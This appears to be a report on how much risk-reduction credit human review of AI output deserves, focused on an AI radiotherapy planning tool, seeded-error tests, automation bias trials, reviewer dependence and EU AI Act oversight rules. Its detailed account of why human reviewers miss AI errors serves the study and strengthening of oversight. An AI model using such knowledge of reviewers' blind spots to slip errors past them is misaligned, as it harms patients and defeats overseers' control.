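Neither published test fully met the third condition. Participants in the 2023 test worked on a video call while a member of the development team watched, which probably made them more careful than usual. The physicists in the 2026 test used their normal planning system, but no patient was waiting for the plans, and it is hard to say whether that made them more or less careful.

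### The 2023 tests

The 2023 team tested three points at which a person approves something before the tool carries on.

| Reviewers | What they reviewed | Seeded errors | Errors caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four trainee oncologists | Ten plan orders | Wrong lymph nodes, wrong dose | 6 of 8 |
| Five new trainees, after a change to the display | The same ten orders | The same two | 10 of 10 |
| Five radiation therapists | 15 CT scans | Scan cut off at the sides, wrong treatment boundary, wrong aiming point | 13 of 15 |
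| Medical physicists | Five sets of contours | Slices missing from the target | None |

Both errors the first trainees missed were wrong lymph nodes. The order form listed the nodes for three target volumes in one dense block, and trainees said mistakes were easy to overlook. The researchers then separated the left side of the neck from the right on the form.

In the FMEA, the team had given the wrong-nodes error a detection score of 2, meaning they expected staff to catch it nearly every time. Half of the trainees missed it. The score also covers all the later checks, so this one result doesn't prove it wrong, but it is a good reason to review it. With a score of 7, the error's risk priority number would have been 140 instead of 40, above the team's threshold of 125.

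One therapist named all three errors aloud but was then distracted by something nearby and approved every scan. The published table lists one catch for this therapist. If a catch counted only when it protected the patient, this therapist would have none, and the group's total would be 12 of 15.

The contour review had the worst results. The first physicist caught one of two errors, but the researchers then found a software bug that made the tool report no edits where somebody had deleted slices. They fixed it and started again with a single error, which every remaining physicist missed. The physicists said the step felt like a chore rather than a check because they had to find a file, upload it and match the names of the organs. Some also did not feel entitled to question a physician's outlines. The researchers concluded that this step could not serve as quality assurance for contours, and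 that an oncologist would have to review them thoroughly before approving the plan.

Participants also rated their confidence from 1 to 5, and the ratings were a poor guide to performance. The therapist who approved every scan gave a 5. Among the first four trainees, the only one who gave a 5 had missed half of the errors, while both trainees who caught every error gave a 4.

### Five physicists and four wrong margins

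Court and colleagues seeded errors in five of their 20 plans. Four plans had the 3 mm margins described earlier, and two had a prescription of 66 gray instead of 60 (one plan had both errors). The table shows what each physicist did about the margins. The letters were added for this report, and the false alarm counts were calculated from the published percentages.

| Physicist | Wrong margins caught, out of 4 | Correct margins flagged, out of 16 | Specificity |
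|---|---|---|---|
| A | 4 | 6 | 63% |
| B | 4 | 11 | 31% |
| C | 4 | 14 | 13% |
| D | 0 | 0 | Did not check |
| E | 0 | 0 | Did not check |

Specificity is the share of correct cases that a reviewer passes. Together the physicists missed 8 of their 20 chances to catch a wrong margin, which is the 40% miss rate in the earlier event tree.

The physicists did better on prescriptions and never flagged a correct one. Court and colleagues report that the physicists caught 80% of the wrong prescriptions, but their counts give 70%, since four of the five physicists caught the error in the first ten plans and three caught the one in the second ten. In the text, they also mention two wrong prescriptions in the second ten plans, but their list of plans shows only one.

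The false alarms would be a serious problem in practice. The imaginary clinics in the event tree order 9,950 correct plans a year. Physicist A would wrongly flag about 3,700 of them, and physicist C about 8,700, to catch 50 real errors. If each false alarm took ten minutes to resolve (an invented figure), resolving them all would take 620 to 1,450 hours a year. Colleagues would also soon stop taking the flags seriously.

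When errors are rare, most alarms are false even if specificity is high. *ESR Essentials*, a guide to performance measures for radiologists, gives the example of software that looks for blood clots in the lungs with a specificity of 95%. If 3% of patients have a clot, 63% of alarms are false. A physicist with the same specificity would wrongly flag about 500 plans a year while looking for the 50 with wrong margins.

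### Sensitivity and decision threshold

Two reviewers can have different miss rates because one is better at telling wrong plans from right ones, or because one needs less evidence before objecting. Signal detection theory separates the ability to tell right and wrong plans apart, called sensitivity, from the amount of evidence a reviewer needs before objecting, called the decision threshold or criterion.

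Both are calculated from the catch rate and the false alarm rate. The function z converts a percentage into a position on a bell curve, measured in standard deviations from the middle. For example, 50% becomes 0, 84% becomes 1, 16% becomes −1 and 2.3% becomes −2.

sensitivity = z(catch rate) − z(false alarm rate)

threshold = −½ × [z(catch rate) + z(false alarm rate)]

Suppose a cautious reviewer catches 84% of wrong plans and flags 16% of correct ones. The sensitivity is 1 − (−1) = 2 and the threshold is 0. A relaxed reviewer catches 50% and flags 2.3%, which gives a sensitivity of 0 − (−2) = 2 and a threshold of 1. The two are therefore equally good at telling wrong plans from correct ones. Over the clinics' 10,000 plans, the cautious reviewer would miss 8 of the 50 errors and raise about 1,600 false alarms, while the relaxed one would miss 25 and raise about 230. Urging the relaxed reviewer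 to be more suspicious would reduce the misses but raise more false alarms, whereas a clearer display could reduce both.

The same arithmetic gives different sensitivities for the three physicists who "caught every error". The formula doesn't work with a perfect score, so analysts often replace it with a slightly lower one, here 3.5 out of 4. Physicist A then has a sensitivity of about 1.5, physicist B about 0.7, and physicist C exactly 0. Somebody who flagged 14 plans in 16 at random would catch all four errors 59% of the time. The chance of getting physicist A's result by luck is about 2%.

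The experiment gives good evidence that one of the five physicists could tell a wrong margin from a right one. Four errors are too few to conclude that physicist C could not.

### How many people and how many errors

Each physicist in the margin experiment caught either all four wrong margins or none of them. Each physicist's result on one margin therefore determined the other three, so the 20 reviews gave little more information about the miss rate than five reviews by different physicists would have. The 95% interval for the miss rate is 19% to 64% if the 20 reviews are treated as independent, but widens to the 5% to 85% mentioned earlier if each physicist is counted once.

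The test of the 2023 display change has the same weakness. Two of the first four trainees, who used the old display, missed an error, and none of the next five, who used the new one, did. If the display made no difference, both trainees who missed an error would be in the first group by chance one time in six. The test therefore doesn't show that the new display reduced missed errors, although the change was sensible and all five trainees who used it preferred it.

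A clinic needs many trials to prove that its reviewers are good at catching errors. The formula used earlier for software that never fails in testing gives the number of trials, with missed errors in place of software failures.

| To show, with 95% confidence, a miss rate below | Independent trials needed with no misses |
|---|---|
| 45% | 5 |
| 10% | 29 |
| 1% | 299 |

A single miss raises the requirement for 10% from 29 trials to 46.

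What counts as an independent trial depends on the question. A developer who wants to know how physicists in general will perform needs to test 29 physicists, preferably from different hospitals. All five in the margin experiment came from one institution. A clinic that wants to know only about its own five physicists can test each of them repeatedly, but it should examine their results separately, because an average miss rate of 40% would hide how much a patient's safety depends on which physicist reviews the plan.

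Showing that a review is unreliable takes less testing than showing that it is reliable. Court and colleagues argue that more testing would be unlikely to change their conclusion, because the review had already failed to catch errors reliably. This is fair, since finding two physicists who don't check margins is enough to rule out relying on every physicist to do so, although two are far too few to establish that the miss rate is 40%.

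### When errors are rare

In the margin experiment, one plan in five had a wrong margin, and one in four had some seeded error. In the event tree, the rate is one plan in 200. People miss a larger share of the things they search for when those things are rare, so a test with many errors may overestimate how reliably a reviewer would catch them in practice.

The best-known demonstration is an experiment by Wolfe and colleagues, which *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect* summarises. People missed 7% of the targets when half of the images contained one, and 30% when only 1% did. *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI* (2026) found the same pattern in people who label data for AI systems. In one of its experiments, where a tenth of the cases contained a target, individual labellers missed more than half of the targets.

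*The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) combined 62 such comparisons from 29 publications. When targets became rare, people's decision threshold rose by about 1.8 standard deviations, while their sensitivity barely changed. They could still tell a target from a distractor, but they needed more evidence before reporting one. The cautious and relaxed reviewers in the calculation above could therefore be the same person, cautious in a test where errors are common and relaxed in ordinary work where they are rare.

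The effect did not differ reliably between novices and professionals such as radiologists and airport screeners. Its size is uncertain. Small studies tended to find larger effects, which can be a sign that researchers left weaker results unpublished. The effect was also stronger when participants learned after every case whether they were right, because the feedback kept confirming that there was nothing to find. Plan reviewers seldom get feedback like that. Most experiments set the rate of targets between 2% and 5%, and few went below 1%, so these figures are not a sound basis for converting a test result into a miss rate for errors that occur in one of every 200 plans (0.5%).

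A clinic could avoid the problem by seeding errors at their natural rate, but seeding 29 errors at a rate of one in 200 would take 5,800 plans. It is more practical to start with a short test that contains many errors. If reviewers miss errors when they are common, they are unlikely to do better when errors are rare. If reviewers do well, the clinic can treat the result as a best case and seed a few errors in routine work to see how far performance drops.

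Airports already do something similar. *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* (Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2026) describes Threat Image Projection, a system that inserts a fictitious gun or explosive into the X-ray image of a real bag. A screener who spots it learns at once that it was a test. Managers track each screener's results, and anyone who falls below the monthly standard must retrain.

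Becker and colleagues tested whether inserted targets also make people better at finding real ones. Students searched for a rare T or O among similar letters, and the researchers added trials that always contained a target. In the version with eye tracking, the students found 68.0% of the real targets without the added trials and 75.6% with them, and false alarms did not rise significantly. The students got better at finding a type of target only if that type sometimes appeared in the added trials. When every added trial contained a T, they got no better at finding an O.

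A clinic that seeds only wrong margins should therefore expect its reviewers to improve only at catching wrong margins, so it needs to rotate the kinds of error it seeds. It might also get a smaller benefit than the students did, because the researchers inserted one extra trial for every three real ones, and no radiotherapy department will review fake plans at that rate. Their last experiment suggests that the benefit came from making targets seem more common, so it may fade if the clinic stops seeding errors, and reviewers may then catch a smaller share of errors than the clinic measured.

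### Does AI make people worse at checking?

A seeded-error test measures how often a reviewer misses errors but doesn't explain why. Automation bias may not have caused the physicists' misses. Court and colleagues note that three reviewers in five checking margins is in line with a survey of ordinary physics practice, so the other two might also have skipped margins in a plan that a colleague made by hand. Researchers need a comparison group to show that the AI caused the misses.

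*AI-Assisted Safety Assessment* (Stein, 2026) distinguishes two forms of automation bias: errors of omission, in which a person fails to act because the system gave no warning, and errors of commission, in which a person follows a wrong recommendation despite evidence against it. Most of the recent trials concern errors of commission, because wrong advice is easy to plant.

Newer systems also do whole tasks on their own, which leaves people to judge finished work. *Looks Fine to Me* (2026) had 36 people complete programming tasks with an AI agent that sometimes produced correct work, sometimes failed visibly and sometimes left a hidden defect. Participants who missed the hidden defects were often highly confident. Some ran only generic checks that could not have revealed the problem, and others saw the evidence but misread it. The margin experiment also had both kinds of reviewer.

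Showing people an AI's answers can make them more accurate when the AI is right without helping them when it is wrong, which is when they are most needed. In *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026), people worked on 122 questions about which the AI had low confidence. The AI got 46 right and 76 wrong. Seeing its top two answers made people much more accurate on the 46 but brought no meaningful gain on the 76.

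A randomised trial in Pakistan in 2025, *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, tested 44 doctors who had completed a 20-hour course that covered how to evaluate AI output critically. They had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult ChatGPT's recommendations, which about 70% did, according to NEJM Clinician. Half of the doctors got unaltered recommendations and scored 84.9%. The others got recommendations with serious errors in three of the six cases and scored 73.3%. The adjusted difference across all six cases was 14.0 percentage points, with a 95% interval of 8.3 to 19.7. If scores on the three cases without errors were unaffected, the loss on the other three was about twice as large.

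*Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients* (Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues, 2023), an American trial, tested the effects of good and bad AI advice. The researchers gave 457 hospital clinicians written cases of patients with acute breathing failure. Without AI, the clinicians' diagnoses were 73.0% accurate. A standard AI model raised accuracy by 2.9 percentage points, or by 4.4 if it also showed an image-based explanation. A model that the researchers had deliberately biased lowered accuracy by 11.3 points.

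On those figures, the AI does more good than harm only if it gives the biased advice in fewer than about one in five cases. The estimate is rough because clinicians who saw bad advice more often might learn to distrust it. But it shows why a tool that raises average accuracy in a trial can still need a reviewer who can recognise its failures.

Experience helps overseers catch AI errors to some extent. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI's effects on clinical reasoning, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions from what they believed was a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Inexperienced radiologists gave the correct rating 79.7% of the time when the suggestion was correct and 19.8% when it was wrong. For the most experienced, the figures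 were 82.3% and 45.5%. These drops are alarming, but hospitals would be unlikely to buy a product that was wrong 30% of the time, and radiologists who met so many errors in real work would presumably notice.

These trials all used artificial cases or planted errors. One randomised trial in real consultations, *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions*, found no sign that doctors had copied a chatbot's assessments. A classifier could barely distinguish the notes of doctors who had the chatbot's help from those of doctors who didn't. This is evidence that doctors don't automatically adopt whatever an AI writes. But the trial had no planted errors, so it can't show whether the doctors would have caught a bad assessment.

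The trials also measure different things, and few of their results are miss rates. *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), a study of pathologists' work with AI, recommends counting how often a person gives a correct answer, sees wrong advice and changes to a wrong answer. Stein puts this rate at 6% to 11% across clinical studies. The measure isolates the AI's influence, but it works only if people record an answer before they see the output, which a physicist reviewing a finished plan does not do.

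### Which interventions helped

*Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* (Qazi, Ali and colleagues, 2026) reports the most encouraging recent result, from a follow-up similar in design to the Pakistani trial. In it, 72 physicians with AI training reviewed six cases, each with ChatGPT's recommendation, and three of the recommendations contained serious planted errors. Half of the physicians also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on a benchmark and, for each case, a traffic light showing how three other language models rated the recommendation. This half scored 7.6 points higher than the control group (95% interval 1.4 to 13.9).

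The trial tested both cues together, so it can't show which one helped. The traffic light seems the more likely cause, because it showed physicians where to look. But it works only if the other models detect the error, and an error they all miss would get a reassuring green light.

Explanations have a mixed record. In Jabbour and colleagues' trial, the biased model lowered clinicians' accuracy by 11.3 points without explanations and 9.1 points with them, a difference that was not statistically significant. The confidence interval for the difference ran from 2.7 points worse with explanations to 7.2 points better, so a modest benefit remains possible. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* describes a similar result for 35 neurosurgeons reading brain scans. AI predictions raised their accuracy from 82.5% to 87.7%, and also highlighting the parts of the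 image that influenced the AI raised it only to 88.5%.

Written reasoning may work better, since a doctor can check it step by step. *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy* tested several explanation formats on 101 American radiologists, who each read 20 real cases. According to *LLM Reasoning Format Shapes Radiology Accuracy*, a report in the trade press, step-by-step reasoning improved accuracy most, while a list of possible diagnoses made radiologists more likely to follow wrong advice. A clinic therefore can't assume that a particular kind of explanation is a safeguard without testing it.

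Extra information on the screen can fail in the same way. Court and colleagues added a reference outline to the first ten plans, drawn 5 mm from the prostate and other targets, and asked the physicists to review the plans again. The outline did not reduce false alarms. It came from the clinic's own planning system, so it had the small software differences described earlier, and the standard margin around the prostate is not 5 mm in any direction. Physicists still had to judge by eye whether a gap of a millimetre or so mattered.

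Teaching people about automation bias is probably not enough, judging by how the trained physicians did in the 2025 trial, although that trial had no untrained group for comparison. Stein cites aviation research in which practice with deliberate failures helped more than warnings that failures could happen. In the same literature, people made fewer errors of both kinds when they felt personally accountable for the outcome, and having to comply with a procedure gave less protection.

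The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people checked an AI's suggested labels. They were less likely to correct a wrong label if doing so took extra effort, or if they had a favourable view of AI. A physicist who rejects one of the Radiation Planning Assistant's complex plans may have to make a new one by hand. A test in which rejecting a plan takes only a click could therefore overstate how many bad plans the physicist would reject in practice.

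## Deciding how much credit to give human oversight

Giving a control credit means lowering the estimated risk because the control exists. If a clinic multiplies the rate at which its AI is wrong by the rate at which its reviewers miss errors, the estimated risk of an uncaught error can be several times too low, because the cases the AI gets wrong are often hard for the reviewer too, and because the reviewer has already seen the AI's answer.

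### Which miss rate to multiply

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a tool outlines organs for 1,000 patients, 100 of whom have unusual anatomy.

| | Ordinary anatomy | Unusual anatomy | All patients |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patients | 900 | 100 | 1,000 |
| Wrong outlines | 9 | 20 | 29 |
| Share of errors the reviewer misses | 10% | 60% | 44% |
| Errors that get through | 0.9 | 12 | 12.9 |

The clinic tests the reviewer by planting errors in the scans of randomly chosen patients. Nine in ten of those patients have ordinary anatomy, so the test gives a miss rate of 15%. Multiplying 29 errors by 15% predicts that about four will get through. In fact 13 do, because most of the tool's errors are in the patients whose scans the reviewer also finds hard to read. The right calculation is:

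chance that an error gets through = AI's error rate × overseer's miss rate on the cases the AI gets wrong

The average miss rate can also make human oversight look less reliable than it is, because people may easily catch some of the software's errors. For example, a stray wire on a scan might fool the software every time but rarely fool a person.

The simplest way to measure the right rate is to collect outputs the tool actually got wrong and hide them among correct ones. Artificial errors are a fair substitute only if the tester puts them in the kinds of case the tool tends to get wrong. Typing errors are less of a problem, since a user is about as likely to mistype a margin for an easy patient as for a difficult one. The 40% miss rate in the earlier event tree came from wrong margins themselves, so it needs no correction for hard cases.

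Reviewers also perform differently once they have seen an answer. Stein cites a study in which trainee doctors read heart traces with 57% accuracy unaided and 48% when a computer gave them deliberately wrong readings. A test of their unaided skill would therefore have understated their error rate with a faulty system. The gap was much larger in the mammogram experiment described earlier, where inexperienced radiologists got roughly 38% wrong overall but 80% wrong when the AI's suggestion was wrong.

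Human oversight needs to be tested because reviewers may not do what they say they would. In cockpit simulations that Stein describes, pilots shut down an engine in response to a false automated alert after saying they would not do so.

In the worst case, the overseer has no separate view of the problem. Patriot missile crews shot down a British Tornado and a US Navy F/A-18 during the 2003 invasion of Iraq, killing three people, after the system had classified the aircraft as threats. According to Stein, a later analysis attributed the shootdowns to unwarranted trust in those classifications and to training that had not stressed checking them independently. An assessor who multiplied the classifier's error rate by a typical operator's error rate would have counted the system and its crew as two separate barriers, when together they provided little more protection than one.

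### What a second reviewer adds

If one reviewer misses 40% of errors, two reviewers should together miss 16% (0.4 × 0.4), provided that the second is no more likely than usual to miss an error that the first missed. That is seldom true of colleagues who trained together and look at the same screen. THERP, the nuclear handbook method described earlier, has an equation for each of five levels of dependence between reviewers. Each equation uses the second reviewer's ordinary miss rate, N, to give their miss rate on errors that the first reviewer has already missed. The last two columns assume that both reviewers ordinarily miss 40% of errors (N = 0.4) and use the event tree, in which clinics produce 50 wrong margins a year and one in ten of the patients treated with them is harmed.

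| Dependence | Second reviewer's miss rate after a first miss | With N = 0.4 | Both miss | Patients harmed a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | N | 0.40 | 0.16 | 0.8 |
| Low | (1 + 19N) ÷ 20 | 0.43 | 0.17 | 0.9 |
| Moderate | (1 + 6N) ÷ 7 | 0.49 | 0.19 | 1.0 |
| High | (1 + N) ÷ 2 | 0.70 | 0.28 | 1.4 |
| Complete | 1 | 1.00 | 0.40 | 2.0 |

The equations are easier to remember as mixtures of repeated mistakes and independent review. Low dependence means that the second reviewer repeats the first one's mistake in one case out of 20 and works independently in the other 19. The second reviewer repeats the mistake in one case out of seven under moderate dependence, and in one out of two under high dependence. THERP's developers chose these proportions by judgement, so the third decimal place of any result is not meaningful.

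Dependence between reviewers reduces the credit they should get most when the reviewers are good. Two independent reviewers who each miss 1% of errors would both miss the same error about once in 10,000. With high dependence, they would both miss about one in 200, or 50 times as many. For the reviewers in the table, who each miss 40%, high dependence less than doubles the number of errors both miss. A claim that two excellent checks make an error nearly impossible therefore most needs evidence that the checks are independent.

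To choose a level, an analyst can use the questions in SPAR-H, the simplified method described earlier: whether the same crew does both tasks, whether the tasks happen close together in time and in the same place, and whether the second person gets any new cues. For plan reviews, the last question probably matters most. A second physicist who reads the same reassuring dose figures has no more reason than the first to suspect the margin, even if the review happens a week later in another building.

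The margin experiment is slightly more encouraging. Only two of the five physicists missed the wrong margins, so one of the ten possible pairs would have missed them. Pairing the physicists at random would have cut the miss rate from 40% to 10%, which is better than the 16% expected from independent reviewers. But each physicist worked alone, not knowing that anyone else would check the plan. A physicist who sees a colleague's signature on a plan may well check it less carefully.

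Stein cites an experiment that supports this worry. Teams were no better than individuals at responding to irregularities that the automation had failed to flag. In THERP's terms, that is close to complete dependence, where the second person adds nothing. People who work as a team can see one another relax, so two separate reviews might do better, particularly if the second reviewer doesn't know the first one's verdict. A clinic that wants credit for the second signature should test the pair together, under the arrangement it will use.

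### The process industry's limit

Engineers at chemical plants have been deciding for decades how much to trust operators. In layer of protection analysis, they start with the frequency of the event that begins an accident and multiply it by the probability that each safeguard fails. If cooling fails once in ten years, the operator fails to respond one time in ten and the relief valve fails one time in 100, the accident should happen about once in 10,000 years. The multiplication is valid only if the safeguards are independent, which is why independence is one of the barrier tests described earlier.

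Wen (2023), in *The Digital Divide in Process Safety*, lists a typical probability of 0.1 that an operator's response to an alarm fails, and 0.01 that a trained person who is not under stress makes an error. Process engineers commonly treat 0.1 as the lowest failure probability they can claim for an operator's response without further justification, such as a detailed human reliability analysis.

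The two figures are easy to confuse. A trained person might fail to turn the correct valve one time in 100, but an operator responding to an alarm also has to notice it and work out what it means. An assessor who picked 0.01 for a physicist's review would be using the error rate for a different task.

Even 0.1 is optimistic for many people who oversee AI, because it assumes that an alarm has already alerted them to a problem. At that rate, five of the 50 wrong plans would get past the margin check and one patient would be harmed every two years. At the experiment's 40% miss rate, 20 plans would get through and two patients would be harmed every year. Wen also observes that researchers usually study human error separately from AI failure and pay too little attention to the combination. The calculation should use operators' performance after the automation has failed, because that is typically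 when they intervene.

### What 20 successful drivers show

ISO 26262 limits the credit for drivers through its controllability classes, which depend on the share of people who could avoid the harm.

| Controllability class | Share able to avoid harm | Successful test drivers needed, with no failures, to show it at 95% confidence |
|---|---|---|
| C0, controllable in general | Practically everyone | Not something a test of this kind can show |
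| C1, simply controllable | 99% or more | 299 |
| C2, normally controllable | 90% to 99% | 29 |
| C3, difficult to control or uncontrollable | Less than 90% | None |

A better controllability class saves the manufacturer work. For a malfunction that could kill and would be dangerous in everyday driving, a rating of C2 instead of C3 lowers the required safety level from D, the strictest, to C.

Suppose a carmaker gives 20 drivers a simulated steering fault and all 20 stay in their lane. If only 86% of all drivers could do this, 20 successes in a row would still happen 5% of the time (0.86²⁰). We can therefore be 95% confident that at least 86% of drivers can cope with the fault. This calculation uses the sample-size formula for seeded errors, with drivers in place of trials, but solves for the success rate instead of the sample size.

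The standard's guidance accepts 20 successes out of 20 as adequate support for class C2, although with that result up to 14% of drivers might still fail, slightly more than the 10% the class allows. A bigger doubt is whether the test drivers resemble real ones. Someone trying a new car on a test track is probably watching the road, while a driver who needs to correct the steering in real use may have had nothing to do for half an hour.

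By the same standard, a result of three physicists out of five would put the margin check in C3. A car engineer would give the reviewer only the minimum credit and require the most from the rest of the design.

### The order of controls in medical devices

The medical device standard, ISO 14971, ranks the kinds of risk control but sets no maximum on the credit given to human oversight. Manufacturers must consider safe design first, then protective measures, and only then warnings, instructions and training. The final draft of ISO's machine-learning guidance, ISO/TS 24971-2 (CEN, 2026), gives examples for each rank.

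- Safe design includes data entry fields that accept only realistic values.
- Protective measures include alarm signals and "human oversight with intervention mechanisms".
- Information and training include a strategy for handing control from the device to the user, and instructions for keeping users' skills up.

For the prostate margin, a form that rejects a 3 mm margin ranks above a physicist who can block the plan, and the physicist ranks above a paragraph in the user guide. The distinction between the second and third ranks is useful for AI generally. A person who can see a problem and stop it is a protective measure, but if the device merely passes a difficult case to whoever is there, the manufacturer can't claim to have done much more than supply information.

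ISO 14971 also requires manufacturers to verify that each control exists and that it works. CEN's draft suggests usability evaluation as a way to show that an intervention feature is effective during human oversight. But a usability study can show that every physicist finds the button that rejects a plan without showing that any of them would notice a plan that should be rejected. The study can test whether they would notice only if it includes wrong outputs.

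The draft adds that the overall judgement of remaining risk should cover "silent" failures, in which the device goes wrong without alerting the user. An undersized margin in a plan that otherwise looks sound is a clear example. Because there is no alarm, the manufacturer can't claim credit for an operator responding to one.

### What European law requires

The EU's AI Act puts most of its duties for high-risk systems on the provider, the organisation that develops a system or sells it under its own name. The deployer is the organisation that uses the system.

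Article 9 requires the provider to run a risk management process throughout the system's life. The provider must identify the known and reasonably foreseeable risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, estimate them for both intended use and foreseeable misuse, and reduce them until the remaining risk is acceptable. The order of measures resembles the medical one, with design first, then controls for the risks that design can't remove, then information and training for deployers. Providers must also test the system against metrics and probabilistic thresholds chosen in advance. Article 9 doesn't specify whether those tests have to include the overseer.

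Article 14 requires providers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) summarises the main requirements: overseers should be able to understand the system's capacities and limits, interpret its output correctly, stay aware of automation bias, decide not to use an output, override it, and halt the system in a safe state. Gaube and colleagues describe this oversight as a way to deal with the risks that technical safeguards can't eliminate, so it comes after design and does not replace it.

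A stricter rule applies to systems that identify people remotely from biometric data, such as facial recognition. With some exceptions, nobody may act on a match until at least two competent people have separately verified it. If both people see the same blurred image beside the same suggested name, the dependence equations also apply to them, and the second confirmation may add very little.

None of these requirements applies yet. A 2026 amendment postponed them, and the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a briefing updated in October 2026, gives the current dates:

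- 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in the Act's Annex III. National Law Review names employment, education, credit assessment, law enforcement and critical infrastructure among them.
- 2 August 2028 for AI in products that already fall under EU safety law, such as medical devices. An AI planning tool for European hospitals would normally belong here.

According to *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, Articles 2 and 3*, the amendment moves AI in machines out of the full high-risk regime, and the European Commission must write equivalent requirements into the machinery rules, also by 2 August 2028. Cars have been under separate vehicle legislation since the original Act.

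### What the draft standards add

A provider that follows a harmonised European standard is legally presumed to comply with the matching part of the Act. The amending law, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), cites the late arrival of these standards as one reason compliance had become harder than expected. By October 2026, only the standard on quality management had appeared, and those on risk and oversight were still drafts.

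CEN-CENELEC's draft *AI Risk Management* (2026) defines risk the same way the medical standard does. It includes a hierarchy of controls and a clause on verifying them. Providers must set objective criteria for the risks they will accept, but the draft doesn't specify an acceptable level of risk, so it doesn't set a maximum credit for human oversight.

DIN's *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026), a draft the German standards body published for comment in August, covers oversight in more detail. It divides oversight into reviewing outputs afterwards, intervening after an alert, and monitoring continuously. This is a helpful start because a miss rate measured for one of these is weak evidence about the others. Its clauses also address the time available to react, overloaded overseers, and systems too fast for anyone to intervene in real time. Another clause limits the residual risk when the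 provider leaves an oversight measure to the deployer, and another covers ways to keep the reviewers of biometric matches independent of each other.

The draft treats awareness of automation bias and testing for it as separate subjects, and this distinction matters most for deciding how much credit to give oversight. If the final version keeps it, a provider that wants the presumption of compliance would have to do more than warn users about the bias. However, a test for bias may not measure how many errors overseers catch.

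Until the standards are ready, organisations can use interim guidance such as the *Human oversight guideline* (2025), which gives practical recommendations from AESIA, Spain's AI supervisory agency.

### Does the law assume that oversight works?

Ben Green objects that policymakers require human oversight before anyone has shown that people can provide it. A provider could give users a stop button and a page on automation bias, name the user as overseer, and point to a measure for every item on the Article 14 list while most errors still went uncorrected.

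The Act requires providers to enable awareness of automation bias. Laux and Ruschemeier (2025) argue that this focus on providers does not adequately address bias that also comes from the system's design and the setting in which people use it. They also expect the awareness requirement to be hard to enforce. The Pakistani trial supports their criticism, since wrong recommendations still misled doctors trained to judge AI output critically.

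Article 14 requires that oversight be made possible, but this doesn't show that oversight works. VDE, a German engineering association, reads the Act as requiring a design that keeps effective oversight possible at all times. On this reading, a provider whose screen hides the margin has broken the rule, no matter how attentive the physicist was supposed to be. According to VDE, deployers' duties include following the instructions, carrying out the oversight measures, and suspending use if risks or malfunctions arise.

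The reply is right about the text and answers the charge that the law simply hands the problem to the user, but it doesn't answer the practical objection. The law sets no numerical threshold for "effectively", and neither Article 14 nor the deployer's duties include measuring how many errors the overseers catch. The provider can't control whether a hospital allows 15 minutes per plan or five, and the hospital can't redesign the screen. Until a standard requires somebody to test this, an assessor should treat compliance with Article 14 as evidence that an overseer could catch errors, and give no extra credit for it.

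### A rule for giving credit

The limits from these sectors suggest a rule that a clinic can apply before any standard is final. The clinic gives human oversight no credit if it has not been specified, credit up to a cap if it has been specified but not tested, and credit based on the test results if it has been tested. The table applies this rule to the 50 wrong margins a year.

| What the clinic has | Miss rate to assume | Patients harmed a year |
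|---|---|---|
| No specification of the error, the information, the action and the time | 100% | 5 |
| A specification, but no test, for a review without any alarm | 50% | 2.5 |
| A specification, but no test, for a response to a specific alarm | 10% | 0.5 |
| A specification, and 29 independent trials without a miss | 10% | 0.5 |

The 10% cap comes from process safety. If the alarm itself can fail, the team has to count that failure separately. The 50% cap is a judgement, because no standard gives a figure for people who review AI output unprompted. A 10% cap would have been too generous for the Radiation Planning Assistant's reviewers, who missed at least a quarter of the errors in three of the published tests.

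If a test's estimated miss rate is worse than the cap, the clinic should use the estimate at once, even if the test was small. If the estimate is better, the clinic should keep the cap until the upper end of the 95% interval falls below it. The margin experiment's 40% looks better than the 50% cap, but its interval runs up to 85%, so the cap should stay. Without the interval requirement, a clinic could test three physicists on a good day and claim that they never miss. The cap should also have an end date, because otherwise a clinic that suspects its reviewers are poor has a reason never to test them.

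It is sensible to assume high dependence between a first and second reviewer until someone has tested the pair. Two untested reviewers with a cap of 50% each would then together miss 37.5% of errors, rather than the 25% they would miss if they were independent. The clinic can assume less dependence if the second reviewer doesn't see the first one's verdict and uses different information, such as a fresh measurement of the margin.

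Giving no credit to an unspecified review will sometimes overstate the risk. Physicists catch errors that nobody asked them to look for, and a team that ignores this may spend money on a hazard that its staff already handle well. The team can reduce this problem by recording the estimate both with and without the review. If both estimates lead to the same decision, the team doesn't need to settle how much credit the review deserves. For the wrong margins, a form that blocks nine in ten bad entries would prevent four and a half injuries a year if the reviewers catch nothing and nearly two if they catch 60%, so the clinic should change the form in either case.

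## Keeping the estimates current once the system is in use

A miss rate measured before launch applies to reviewers who are new to the tool. A year later, they may have learned its weak points or stopped checking for its errors. A clinic can tell which has happened only if it has kept the right records since the first patient.

### What to record from the first day

| Record | What it is for | How it misleads |
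|---|---|---|
| Every output, with the software version | Turns counts of errors into rates | Hides differences between easy and hard cases |
| Each correction, and what was wrong | Shows the AI errors that reviewers found | Reviewers sometimes "correct" a good output |
| Errors found later, and who found them | Shows what the reviewers missed | Most missed errors never come to light |
| Near misses | Shows which check stopped the error | Staff often fix the problem and move on |
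| Time spent on each review | A fall may be an early sign of skimming | Reviewers also get faster with practice |
| Changes to the model, the form, the staff or the workload | Dates for before-and-after comparisons | Several things may change at once |

For radiotherapy, *From image biomarkers to treatment decisions*, a review of AI in gynaecological cancer, suggests adding treatment delays and early and late side effects to the measures tracked. Stein would also track how often reviewers disagree with the AI and how thoroughly they check its work.

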